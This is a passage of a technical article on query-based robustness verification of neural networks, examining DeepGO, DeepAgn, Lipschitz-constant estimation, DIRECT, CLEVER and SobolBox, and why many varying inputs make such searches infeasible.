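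For safety, $o$ is the largest lead of any label over the original one, and it must never be positive. Ruan and colleagues' printed formula also compares the original label with itself. That lead is always zero, so the maximum can never be negative. A search that stops at a tolerance would then usually end slightly above zero, even for a very safe network, and could not confirm safety. Leaving out the original label fixes this, as they do in their example with the eight varying pixels. A safe network without ties then has a negative maximum, and the search can stop when its proved upper bound falls below zero.

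In terms of the margin, the search decides whether the property holds as soon as $l$ is positive or $u$ is negative. If zero still lies between them when the gap reaches $\varepsilon$, the user can repeat the search with a smaller tolerance. But if the minimum is exactly zero, the search may never decide, however small the tolerance.

Ruan and colleagues' published definition allows each end of a reported range to be off by the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in either direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a reported minimum confidence of 74.36% therefore guarantees only that the true minimum is at least 69.36%.

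### Several inputs at once

The saw-tooth has an equivalent for several varying inputs, in which each V becomes a cone. However, finding the lowest point of a surface made of many cones is a hard problem in itself. DeepGO avoids it by nesting searches over one input at a time, an idea it adapts from work by Gergel, Grishagin and Gergel. For two inputs,

$$\min_{x_1, x_2} w(x_1, x_2) = \min_{x_1} \varphi(x_1), \qquad \varphi(x_1) = \min_{x_2} w(x_1, x_2).$$

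The outer search minimises $\varphi$, which depends only on $x_1$. To evaluate $\varphi$ at a point, it fixes $x_1$ there and runs an inner search over $x_2$. Only the innermost search queries the network.

The outer search needs a Lipschitz constant for $\varphi$, and it can use $K$, the constant for $w$. If $x_1$ moves by a distance $\delta$, $w$ falls by at most $K\delta$ for every $x_2$, so $\varphi$, the minimum of $w$ over $x_2$, also falls by at most $K\delta$.

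The earlier example extends easily to two inputs. Let

$$w(x_1, x_2) = |x_1 - 0.3| + |x_2 - 0.3| + 0.2,$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1 and $K = 2$ for each. For a fixed $x_1$ this is the earlier function raised by $|x_1 - 0.3|$, so each inner search with a tolerance of 0.05 takes the same seven queries. The best value it finds is 0.0125 too high, as before. The outer search therefore works on a copy of the earlier function raised by 0.0125, and it also needs seven evaluations. Altogether the network answers 49 queries.

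The outer search ends with a best value of 0.225 and a lowest floor of 0.18125. This floor is not yet a proved bound because it uses the best values the inner searches found, and each true inner minimum may be lower by up to the inner gap of 0.04375. Subtracting this gap from the floor gives a proved lower bound of 0.1375. The total gap is then 0.0875, twice the gap of a single search.

Ruan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the inner minima are accurate to within $\varepsilon_y$ and the outer search stops at $\varepsilon_x$, the result is accurate to within $\varepsilon_x + \varepsilon_y$. With $d$ varying inputs and the same tolerance $\varepsilon$ at each level, the error is at most $d\varepsilon$. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* covers the related case of a single search with slightly wrong function values, where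 the algorithm takes the largest possible error as a setting.

In DeepGO's experiments with eight varying pixels, Ruan and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but do not specify whether this applies to the final result or to each level. If it applies to each level, the errors could add up to 0.4. In the example with a minimum confidence of 74.36% for "0", the guaranteed confidence would then be only 34.36%, which alone would not rule out a different label. To keep the total at 0.05, each of the eight levels would need a tolerance of 0.00625 and therefore more queries.

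A strictly nested scheme also wastes effort, because it finishes every inner search even where $x_1$ has an unpromising value. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive variant that keeps all the inner searches open. It scores every interval in each search and makes the next query in the search with the highest-scoring interval. They report that this improves performance without affecting convergence.

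### DeepGO against the solvers of its day

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK on finding the output ranges of six ReLU networks, each with two inputs between 0 and 10. SHERLOCK computes output ranges by alternating a gradient-based local search with a solver for linear constraints and on/off choices.

| Hidden layers | Units | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
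| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO was faster in every row, although it ran on a notebook computer and the other two tools ran on a 23-core workstation. The times for those two tools come from the paper that introduced SHERLOCK. Ruan and colleagues trained their own six networks on that paper's data, so the networks compared in each row have the same size and purpose but probably different weights.

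They summarise the result as a 36-fold improvement over SHERLOCK. This is the ratio of the average times, and two networks account for 97% of SHERLOCK's total time. On the other four, DeepGO was between 1.4 and 4.8 times as fast as SHERLOCK. They also report a "nearly 100 fold" improvement over Reluplex. They calculated this by dividing Reluplex's average time on the two networks it finished by DeepGO's average on all six. On those two networks alone, DeepGO was about 290 and 840 times as fast.

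DeepGO's times do not follow network size. The network with 1,000 units took less time than either network with 500. The times vary by a factor of almost 40. Differences in the steepness and shape of the functions the networks had learned probably caused this variation.

These networks have two varying inputs, the setting that suits the method best. For ACAS Xu, which has five, Ruan and colleagues give only orders of magnitude, presumably in seconds: 10² for DeepGO, about the same for an early branch-and-bound verifier, and 10⁴ to 10⁶ for Reluplex. The baseline times again come from the literature. The 2026 competition showed that white-box verifiers have since surpassed all of these figures.

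### Eight pixels of a handwritten digit

The second set of experiments used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Ruan and colleagues shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels, giving each network 196 inputs. They chose 20 images, two for each digit, and marked out four groups of eight pixels by hand. In each analysis, the pixels in one group could take any value between 0 and 1, while the other 188 stayed fixed. There were 560 analyses, one for each combination of network, image and group.

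None of the networks was safe for every image and pixel group. The sixth network had the highest share of safe images. Two of the pixel groups produced more unsafe results than the others for every network. For one image of a 9, changes to a single group could make five of the seven networks classify it as an 8. Under these changes, the deepest network's confidence in "9" ranged from 1.8% to 100%, and the fourth network's from 94.2% to 100%.

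Anyone can check the misclassified images, but a verdict of "safe" depends on $K$. According to the notes published with their code, Ruan and colleagues set $K$ in advance for the comparison with two inputs, but for the digit networks their program estimated it during the search. The paper describes the network in the 74.36% example as "guaranteed to be safe", but the guarantee holds only if the estimate was large enough.

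The paper gives no running times for these analyses. This is a significant omission, because potential users would most want to know how long eight nested searches take. At seven evaluations per level, as in the example above, eight pixels would take $7^8$, or about 5.8 million, queries. The paper lists DeepGO as applicable to networks with millions of neurons, but its largest timed comparison of network sizes stops at 1,000 units.

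### DeepAgn: outputs only, and recurrent networks

DeepAgn uses the same saw-tooth and nesting as DeepGO, and always estimates $K$ from its own queries. Zhang and colleagues also extend the theory to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one piece, or frame, at a time and carry an internal state from each frame to the next.

It is not obvious that a recurrent network has a Lipschitz constant, because its state feeds back into itself. Zhang and colleagues remove the loop by unrolling it. A recurrent network that reads three frames computes the same function as an ordinary network with three copies of its layer in sequence. Dummy units carry the third frame unchanged through the earlier layers to the third copy, where it is used. Every layer of the unrolled network has a limited steepness, so the whole network does too. The proof requires bounded inputs and a fixed sequence length. It shows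 that a valid $K$ exists, but DeepAgn does not compute $K$ from the unrolled layers.

DeepAgn finds the maximum safe radius by bisection, computing the output ranges at each radius it tries. This works because every perturbation set contains all the smaller ones around the same input, so a network that is unsafe at one radius is unsafe at every larger one. Ten steps narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001, and each step requires at least one complete global search.

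Zhang and colleagues describe the maximum safe radius as the point where the confidence range of the original label meets that of a target label. If the ranges do not overlap, the network cannot prefer the target label to the original. But an overlap does not prove that the network can prefer the target, because the two extremes may belong to different inputs. For example, one image might give the original label 45% and the target 10%, with the rest spread thinly over other labels, while another gives them 50% and 48%. The ranges overlap, yet the network chooses the original label for both images. With more than two labels, a search that compares ranges may therefore stop at too small a radius. A search that minimises the margin, meaning the original label's confidence minus the target's on the same input, does not have this problem.

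### The comparison with POPQORN

The main baseline for recurrent networks was the tool in *POPQORN* (2019), which uses the network's weights and bounds the nonlinear parts of the unrolled network between planes. It handles plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, which have additional gates that control what the network stores. The results below are for networks with 64 hidden units. The radius is the average size of change that each tool certified as safe.

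| Network type | Frames | DeepAgn radius | DeepAgn time | POPQORN radius | POPQORN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.134 | 254 s | 0.033 | 1.3 s |
| Plain | 14 | 0.325 | 228 s | 0.234 | 12 s |
| Plain | 28 | 0.355 | 285 s | no result | no result |
| Plain | 56 | 0.437 | 314 s | no result | no result |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.320 | 251 s | 0.0004 | 308 s |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.388 | 382 s | 0.012 | 401 s |
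| LSTM | 28 | 0.647 | 512 s | 0.030 | 532 s |
| LSTM | 56 | 0.634 | 492 s | 0.031 | 557 s |

DeepAgn's radii are larger than POPQORN's throughout, by a factor of up to 800. On plain networks, DeepAgn was much slower in the cases where POPQORN returned a result, and on LSTMs it was slightly faster. Some of the difference in radius probably comes from loose bounds in POPQORN, since white-box verifiers' bounds loosen with depth and an unrolled network with 56 frames is very deep.

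The radii are comparable only if both tools varied the same inputs, because a network might tolerate a change of 0.4 in a handful of pixels but only 0.02 across a whole image. The main text of the paper does not give the number of varying inputs for these results. The number was presumably small for DeepAgn, because its runs took only minutes and, according to the same paper, its running time grows exponentially with the number of varying pixels. If POPQORN had to allow for changes to more inputs, its smaller radii could still be correct.

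Another comparison, on four recurrent networks for MNIST, includes an attack as a check. The attack succeeded at an average radius between 0.62 and 0.84, while the average certified radius was between 0.32 and 0.62 for DeepAgn and at most 0.02 for POPQORN. This order is expected, because a certified radius must not exceed the radius of a successful attack within the same perturbation set. But the averages don't show whether this held for every image, and the same doubt about which inputs varied applies to the attack's radii.

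### Audio and scanned text

In the audio case study, the network classifies one-second recordings of 8,000 values each into 35 categories. Zhang and colleagues varied seven of these values, at positions 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 7,000. The safe radius they report therefore does not cover an attacker who changes any of the other 7,993 values. It also conflicts with another of their statements, as described earlier.

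For the text-recognition network, Zhang and colleagues varied six pixels of a scanned name and looked for the smallest change that alters the reading. In one case a change of 0.0631 made the network read an R as a B, giving "CHEBPIN", with confidences of 49.10% for R and 49.12% for B. In another name a change of 0.464 made it read an L as an I, with confidences of 25.96% and 25.97%. We would expect such near ties if the search has found the edge of the safe region. They call these images ground-truth adversarial examples, meaning that no smaller change to the same six pixels has this effect. That claim, unlike the misreading, depends on the estimated $K$.

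### What independence from network size means

Both papers claim that their method's performance does not depend on the size of the network. This is true of the number of queries, because the saw-tooth algorithm uses only $K$, $\varepsilon$, the range of the inputs and the values it observes. If a network with a hundred units and a network with a hundred million compute the same function, the algorithm makes the same queries to both.

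The time per query does depend on the network's size, because each query is a full pass through the network. An ACAS Xu network needs about 13,000 multiplications per pass, and the image classifier VGG-16 needs about 15 billion. On a processor that performs ten trillion multiplications per second, the arithmetic for 5.8 million queries would take less than a hundredth of a second for ACAS Xu and about two and a half hours for VGG-16. This time still grows much more slowly than that of an exact white-box method, which in the worst case doubles with each undecided unit.

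A GPU can process many queries at once, but the basic algorithm cannot take full advantage of this because each query within a search depends on the results of earlier ones. Ruan and colleagues named parallel computation on GPUs as future work in 2018, as did Zhang and colleagues in 2023.

The measurements for DeepAgn fit this picture only roughly. With seven frames, increasing a plain network from 16 to 256 units raised the time from 118 to 188 seconds, but the network with 128 units took 241 seconds. For LSTMs with 64 units, going from 4 to 56 frames doubled the time, although each pass had 14 times as many steps. The tables report times but not the number of queries, so they cannot show whether the LSTMs with more frames needed fewer queries or whether most of the time went into something other than the network's arithmetic.

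A larger network can also need more queries because its $K$ may be larger. If a verifier calculates $K$ by multiplying the constants of all the layers, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give $K = 1{,}024$, even if the network as a whole is far less steep. In the one-input example above, raising $K$ from 2 to 20 means we need more than two dozen queries to prove $w$ positive, however well we choose them, instead of five.

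The method is most attractive where a long calculation depends on few inputs. Chi Zhang, first author on the DeepAgn paper, applied it to such a case in *Robustness Verification on Learning-enabled Systems with Provable Guarantees* (2024). The tool, DeepNNC, verifies systems in which a neural network repeatedly steers a machine and receives its new state. Many verifiers compute a set of possible states after each step and use it as the input to the next, so their overestimates accumulate. DeepNNC treats the state at a given time as a function of the starting state and optimises that function directly, so its estimation error does not grow with the length of the run. However, the function may well become steeper as the run gets longer, because small differences in the starting state can widen with every step.

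## What if nobody knows how steeply the network can change?

A saw-tooth search wastes queries if $K$ is too large and can produce a false proof if $K$ is too small. Anyone who has the weights can calculate a valid $K$, but it is usually far too large to be useful. We cannot establish a valid $K$ from outputs alone, because there could be a narrow, arbitrarily steep spike between the queried points.

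### Multiplying the constants of the layers

The simplest valid $K$ is the product of the layers' constants. For straight-line distance, a layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU, sigmoid and most other common activation functions never increase distances, so they do not raise the product. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) extended this rule to any function that software can differentiate automatically, using an algorithm they called AutoLip.

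The product is loose because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction the previous layers stretched most. For example, one layer might double its first value and halve its second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return positive inputs unchanged, and the true constant is 1.

Scaman and Virmaux measured the effect on small trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, checking the gradient on a grid approximates the true constant well. Their refinement, SeqLip, accounts for the mismatch between neighbouring layers.

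| Layers | AutoLip (product) | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For ten layers, the product is about 1,100 times too large. The worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to $K$ for one varying input and to $K^2$ for two, so using the product as $K$ would multiply that number by about 1,100 for one input and by more than a million for two.

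For AlexNet, an early image classifier, AutoLip estimated the Lipschitz constant at 36 million and SeqLip at 5.5 million. With the larger figure, even when the top label's score leads the next by 10, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only for input changes of up to 0.0000002 in straight-line distance. Scaman and Virmaux suspected that the true constant is far smaller but left the question open.

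The layer constants that Ruan and colleagues derive for DeepGO can be too large or too small. For a sigmoid layer they use half the norm of the weight matrix, although a quarter is enough. Over ten such layers, this makes the product of the constants 1,024 times larger than necessary. Their formula for softmax, the final step that turns scores into confidences, can give too small a value because it uses the scores instead of the confidences, which determine the slope. With two labels and scores between −0.1 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.11, but the true slope reaches 0.25. A constant of 0.5 would be valid for every softmax layer.

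### Tighter constants require the weights

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the smallest valid $K$ exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with two layers. Jordan and Dimakis showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, it is hard even to approximate this value to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs.

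*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that approximating $K$ within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. It also proves that, unless 3-SAT is easier than most computer scientists believe, the time needed to compute $K$ exactly must grow at least as fast as the network's size raised to a power roughly proportional to the number of inputs $d$. Both finding $K$ and searching with it therefore take less time when the network has few inputs.

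These results again concern the worst case. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses convex programming, a kind of optimisation that standard software solves reliably, to compute upper bounds on $K$. On networks trained on handwritten digits, these bounds were almost equal to the true constant.

A robustness proof can also use a local Lipschitz constant, which only has to hold over the perturbation set and can be much smaller than one that holds for all inputs. If no ReLU unit switches between active and inactive over the set, the local constant is exactly the norm of the gradient at any point in it. Jordan and Dimakis give an algorithm that computes local constants exactly, though it is necessarily slow in the worst case.

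All these methods use the weights, and calculating $K$ again becomes harder as the network grows. Someone who has the weights could also apply bound propagation directly, so a tight $K$ is mainly useful for networks with few varying inputs, where the search is fast.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Designers can also build a network so that a reasonable $K$ is known from the start. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives every layer a constant of 1, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Scaman and Virmaux mention that this technique, spectral normalisation, made it possible to train an image generator on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

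For a classifier of this kind, one query can prove that a prediction is robust. If the vector of scores changes by at most 1 per unit of straight-line distance, the difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit. If the top score leads by 0.6, no change to the input up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.42 can alter the prediction. If all 784 pixels of a digit may change, the same lead certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.015. The owner of a private model could publish such a bound and keep the weights secret, but users would have to trust that it is correct.

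But these networks can be too flat. ReLU discards part of the signal in each layer, so a network whose layers all have a constant of 1 may have a much smaller constant overall, which also shrinks its leads. Scaman and Virmaux calculated this reduction for an idealised case in which each layer stretches strongly in a single random direction. Each activation layer then divides the true constant by about $\pi$, so four activation layers between five weight layers divide it by almost 100. To avoid this, some designers use weight matrices that preserve distances, and activation functions that sort values instead of setting negative ones to zero.

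The approach does not carry over directly to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their central component, attention, replaces each item of a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The standard form, dot-product attention, computes the weights by applying softmax to products of pairs of items. It has no Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A small case shows why. Take three items with the values $t$, $a$ and $-a$, and set all trained weights to 1. The output for the first item is

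$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2} + a\,e^{ta} - a\,e^{-ta}}{e^{t^2} + e^{ta} + e^{-ta}}.$$

At $t = 0$ its slope is $(1 + 2a^2)/3$, which is 1 for $a = 1$, 67 for $a = 10$ and 6,667 for $a = 100$, so no single $K$ covers every $a$. If the inputs are limited, as pixel values are, a constant exists, but in this example it grows with the square of the limit. A transformer stacks many attention layers, and multiplying their constants gives a valid bound only if the inputs to each layer are limited.

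### Estimating K from the queries themselves

DeepAgn always estimates $K$ while the search runs, and DeepGO can do the same. With the queried points $y_0 < y_1 < \dots$ in order, the estimate is

$$K = \eta \, \max_j \left| \frac{w(y_j) - w(y_{j-1})}{y_j - y_{j-1}} \right|, \qquad \eta > 1,$$

that is, the steepest slope between neighbouring queries times a safety factor $\eta$.

Apply this to the earlier example $w(x) = |x - 0.3| + 0.2$, with $\eta = 1.5$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.15$. The queries at 0 and 1 give 0.5 and 0.9. The observed slope is 0.4, so $K = 0.6$, and the floor is

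$$\frac{0.5 + 0.9}{2} - \frac{0.6 \times 1}{2} = 0.4.$$

The best value found is 0.5. The gap of 0.1 is within the tolerance, so the search stops with 0.4 as its lower bound on $w$, even though the true minimum is 0.2.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the search would have continued to a third query, at 0.167, which gives 0.333 and shows the true slope of 1. The estimate of $K$ then rises to 1.5, which is valid, and the lower bound drops from 0.4 to −0.008. DeepAgn's intermediate bounds strictly improve only while the estimate of $K$ stays the same, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as strictly improving during the run.

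A smaller tolerance or a larger safety factor does not always help. The function $|x - 0.5| - 0.2$ has the value 0.3 at both 0 and 1, so the observed slope is zero. $K$ is then zero for every $\eta$, the gap is zero, and the search stops after two queries, wrongly concluding that the function is at least 0.3 when its minimum is −0.2. A program can avoid this particular failure by setting a positive lower bound on $K$, but the published formula does not contain one.

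Ruan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues defend the estimate by considering what happens as the queries fill the interval. The steepest observed slope then approaches the true maximum, and since $\eta$ is greater than 1, the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant. From then on, the bounds are valid. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the update "does not compromise the convergence", which is correct if the queries fill the interval. But a real run stops after finitely many queries, and the stopping rule relies on the same uncertain $K$.

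The queries also may not fill the interval, even if the search never stops. Let $w(x) = x$ between 0 and 1, except for a V-shaped dip between 0.7 and 0.9 that reaches −1 at 0.8. The values at 0 and 1 give a slope of 1, so $K = 1.5$ with $\eta = 1.5$. The search then queries 0.167 and 0.306, which both lie on the straight part, so $K$ does not change. The floor between 0.306 and 1 is now 0.13, which is higher than the value of 0 already found at $x = 0$, so the search never returns to that interval. All later queries crowd towards 0, and the search never finds the dip.

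A cautious user might repeat the search with a larger fixed $K$ and check whether the answer changes. In this example, $K = 3$ gives the same wrong minimum as $K = 1.5$, and only a rerun with $K = 6$ finds the dip. Agreement between two runs is therefore some evidence that $K$ is large enough, but not proof.

Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison. The false safe radius mentioned earlier came from a run with $K = 0.1$. They report that with values of 1 or more, DeepAgn always found the exact maximum safe radius but needed more iterations as $K$ grew. A run with too small a $K$ still meets its stopping rule, so the user gets no warning.

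Measurements by Scaman and Virmaux suggest that underestimates are common in trained networks too. For their network with ten layers and two inputs, simulated annealing, a randomised search for the steepest gradient, found only 5.8, while the data points gave 10.0 and the grid gave 17.1. Multiplying the first two figures by 1.5 gives 8.7 and 15.1, both still below 17.1.

Nesting the searches adds to the risk. With eight varying pixels and seven evaluations per level, there are more than 800,000 innermost searches. If each estimates its own $K$, one that stops too early can pass a wrong minimum to the levels above.

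### Trying every K at once

DIRECT, an algorithm that Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993, does not need $K$. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm and builds a verifier on it. The algorithm scales the input set to a cube with sides of length 1 and queries the centre. It then cuts the cube into thirds, queries the new centres, and keeps dividing the most promising boxes in the same way.

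If $K$ were known, the most promising box would be the one with the lowest possible value, which is the value at its centre minus $K$ times its size. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the size is half the longest side. A small $K$ favours boxes with a low value at the centre, and a large $K$ favours big boxes, where much lower values may lie away from the centre. DIRECT divides every box that would be the best choice for some positive $K$, except those where the possible improvement is negligible.

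On $w(x) = |x - 0.3| + 0.2$, the first query at 0.5 gives 0.4. The next two queries, at the centres of the outer thirds, give 0.333 at 0.167 and 0.733 at 0.833. All three boxes are the same size, so DIRECT divides the left one, which has the lowest value, and finds a value of 0.222 at 0.278. The small box around 0.278 is now the best choice if $K$ is below 1.6, and the larger box around 0.5 is the best choice if $K$ is above 1.6, so DIRECT divides both. After nine queries, its best value is 0.215.

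Every round divides at least one of the largest remaining boxes, because one of them is the best choice when $K$ is large enough. Every region is therefore explored eventually, and the best value found approaches the true minimum for any continuous function. The running estimate does not guarantee this. On the straight line with the hidden dip, one of DIRECT's first three queries happens to fall inside the dip.

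Convergence still does not provide a proof when the run stops, because without $K$ there is no guaranteed lower bound and no way to tell how many more rounds are needed. Wang and colleagues stop at a maximum number of rounds, queries or divisions and estimate the lower bound from slopes between queried points, so their bound has the same weakness as DeepAgn's.

The queries do support a conditional proof. If $K = 2$ is valid in the example, the nine values imply that $w$ is at least 0.178 everywhere. Without any assumption about $K$, they imply that $w$ is positive everywhere unless its slope exceeds 4.4 somewhere. That limit comes from the undivided box around 0.833, where $w$ would have to fall from 0.733 to zero within a distance of 0.167. Readers can then judge whether so steep a slope is plausible.

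### Extrapolating from random gradients

Any sample of slopes probably misses the steepest one, so another approach is to extrapolate beyond the sample. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a score called CLEVER, which does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It works as follows:

1. Choose random points within distance $R$ of the original input, in many batches of equal size.
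2. At each point, compute the size of the gradient of the lead over one rival label, and keep the largest from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has an upper end, which serves as the estimate of $K$.
4. Divide the lead at the original input by this estimate. The result, or $R$ if that is smaller, is the score.

The score estimates a radius within which no adversarial example exists for that rival label. The fitted end point serves the same purpose as $\eta$, but it depends on the spread of the observed maxima rather than on a factor fixed in advance. The score takes little enough computation to be used on large networks. In later tests on ImageNet, CLEVER used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or about 205,000 gradients per score.

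Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each input value to one of 255 steps before a vulnerable network reads it. This barely changes the network's behaviour, but it makes the output constant on each step, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER therefore estimates that the maximum slope is zero and gives the network the best possible score.

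A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant because it has jumps, so CLEVER's theory excludes it. Goodfellow answers this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. The function then has a constant, but the narrower the ramps, the less likely a sample is to land on one. Rounding errors can have a similar effect. For example, a sigmoid unit can be so close to its limit that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning in such cases.

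In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they compute gradients from the scores before softmax, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients. For rounding and similar steps, they propose running the step as usual but computing the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. This substitute gradient reveals the slope of the network behind the step.

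They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network. Against the runner-up label, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when each colour value kept only three of its eight bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Both changes hide the gradients, and neither raised the average score. An attack on the same images succeeded at an average distance of 0.206, which is above all three average scores, as expected of lower bounds.

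This answers the staircase example for designers who know what their network does to its input. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER is meant for these designers, not for evaluators who can't see inside the network. They don't show that the estimate of $K$ is ever an upper limit. Their paper also adds a second-order version based on how quickly the gradient changes, but this version too samples the quantity it would need to bound.

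Rounding is a more basic problem for anyone who can only submit queries. If a service rounds its inputs, its output can jump between two queries that are arbitrarily close together, so the slope can be arbitrarily steep and no valid $K$ exists. But rounding also leaves only finitely many different inputs, and testing all of them gives a proof without using $K$. Suppose a service rounds pixels to 256 levels, and eight pixels may each move by up to two levels in either direction. Each of those pixels then has five possible levels, which gives $5^8$, or 390,625, images to test. If the eight pixels may take any level, there are $256^8$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, images.

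### SobolBox, a competitor without a K

SobolBox, which estimates output ranges from evenly spread sample points, shows how well a query-only tool can perform without using $K$. According to Das's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the tool is based on the assumption that violations, if any, most likely lie near the lowest and highest outputs. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate points around a region, and a local search based on slopes, then looks for counterexamples close to the best points it has found.

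If it finds none, SobolBox passes the observed output ranges to the logic solver Z3. When these ranges exclude a violation, the tool returns "unsat", the competition's term for a proved property. Das himself calls these answers unsound. For problems with binary inputs and outputs, the tool uses a different search and never reports a proof. The limit of 21,201 varying inputs comes from the published table of numbers the tool uses to generate its Sobol points.

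In 2026 SobolBox entered eleven benchmarks, which together contain 1,794 problems. It solved 559 of them, or 31%, with 355 counterexamples and 204 accepted proofs. Two answers counted as incorrect. The total may be low partly because SobolBox computes a separate range for each output. Two ranges can overlap even if one output is higher than the other on every input, and SobolBox then has to answer "unknown".

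If both incorrect answers were false proofs, about 1% of its claimed proofs were wrong. Some accepted proofs could also be false without anyone noticing, but probably only a few. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in two of the eleven benchmarks, ACAS Xu and the sentence classifiers, which contain 1,266 of the 1,794 problems.

An error rate of about 1% is low for a tool that offers no guarantee, but it applies only to these benchmarks. Most of the 1,794 problems have at most 30 varying inputs, which helps any method based on sampling. A user also can't tell from the rate which of the 204 proofs to doubt.

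## Why do thousands of input features defeat the search?

Even if a verifier has a valid $K$ and the network processes a million queries per second, a search over all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit is generally infeasible. The queries must cover every part of the perturbation set, and the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of varying inputs, $d$.

### Covering a cube with queries

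Let each of the $d$ inputs vary between 0 and 1, so that the permitted inputs form a cube with sides of length 1, and let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant of $w$ in the ℓ∞ norm. A query at $y$ shows that $w$ is at least $w(y) - \varepsilon$ at every point within $\varepsilon/K$ of $y$. In the ℓ∞ norm these points form a smaller cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon/K$. If the small cubes cover the large one, the true minimum is at most $\varepsilon$ below the lowest value found. A regular grid achieves this with $K/2\varepsilon$ cubes along each side, or

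$$\left(\frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

queries altogether.

No method can guarantee the same result for every function with fewer queries. Each small cube has a volume of $(2\varepsilon/K)^d$, so fewer of these cubes cannot fill a cube of volume 1, and some point lies more than $\varepsilon/K$ from every query. Suppose every query returns 0.6. The function may equal 0.6 everywhere, or it may have a dip around the uncovered point that falls with slope $K$ to more than $\varepsilon$ below 0.6 and ends before the nearest query. Both functions give identical answers, so a verifier that claims a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ is wrong about one of them. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are the same for both functions.

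The table shows the count for $K/2\varepsilon = 10$ (for example, $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$) and for a much easier problem with $K/2\varepsilon = 2$.

| Varying inputs | Example | Queries for $K/2\varepsilon = 10$ | Queries for $K/2\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | DeepGO's comparison with SHERLOCK | 100 | 4 |
| 8 | DeepGO's groups of pixels | 100 million | 256 |
| 784 | MNIST digit | $10^{784}$ | $10^{236}$ |
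| 3,072 | CIFAR image | $10^{3{,}072}$ | $10^{925}$ |
| 150,528 | 224 × 224 colour image | $10^{150{,}528}$ | $10^{45{,}313}$ |

If a search tests every combination of ten values per input at a million queries per second, eight inputs take 100 seconds and thirteen take almost four months. A computer ten times as fast can handle only one more input in the same time.

Overestimating $K$ by a factor of $c$ also multiplies the grid count by $c^d$. With eight varying inputs, the 1,100-fold overestimate for Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network would multiply it by about $2 \times 10^{24}$.

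### When one query is enough

A query that returns a positive margin $m(y)$ rules out a counterexample at every point closer than $m(y)/K$ to $y$. If the margin at the original image exceeds $Kr$, a single query there verifies the whole perturbation set, however many inputs vary.

Just beyond that radius, the number of queries needed depends heavily on $d$. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.6 and $K = 2$, one query is enough for any $r$ below 0.3. Now let $r = 0.31$, and suppose the margin is 0.6 everywhere. Each query settles a cube with sides of 0.6, while the perturbation set has sides of 0.62. Any two corners of the set differ by 0.62 in at least one input, so no query can settle two corners. The set has $2^d$ corners, so the proof takes at least $2^d$ queries (a grid with two query points per input achieves this number). Raising $r$ from 0.29 to 0.31 therefore increases the number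 of queries from one to 256 for eight pixels, and from one to about $10^{236}$ for a whole digit.

The condition $m(x_0) > Kr$ also tends to become harder to meet as $d$ grows. The ℓ∞ norm lets every input move by $r$ at once, and the effects of these moves can add up. For a differentiable margin, the smallest valid $K$ is the largest value over the set of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

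If each of a digit's 784 pixels can change the margin at a rate of up to 0.01, the sum of these rates can reach 7.84. Inputs that don't affect the margin add nothing to the sum, so $K$ grows with the number of inputs that do affect it.

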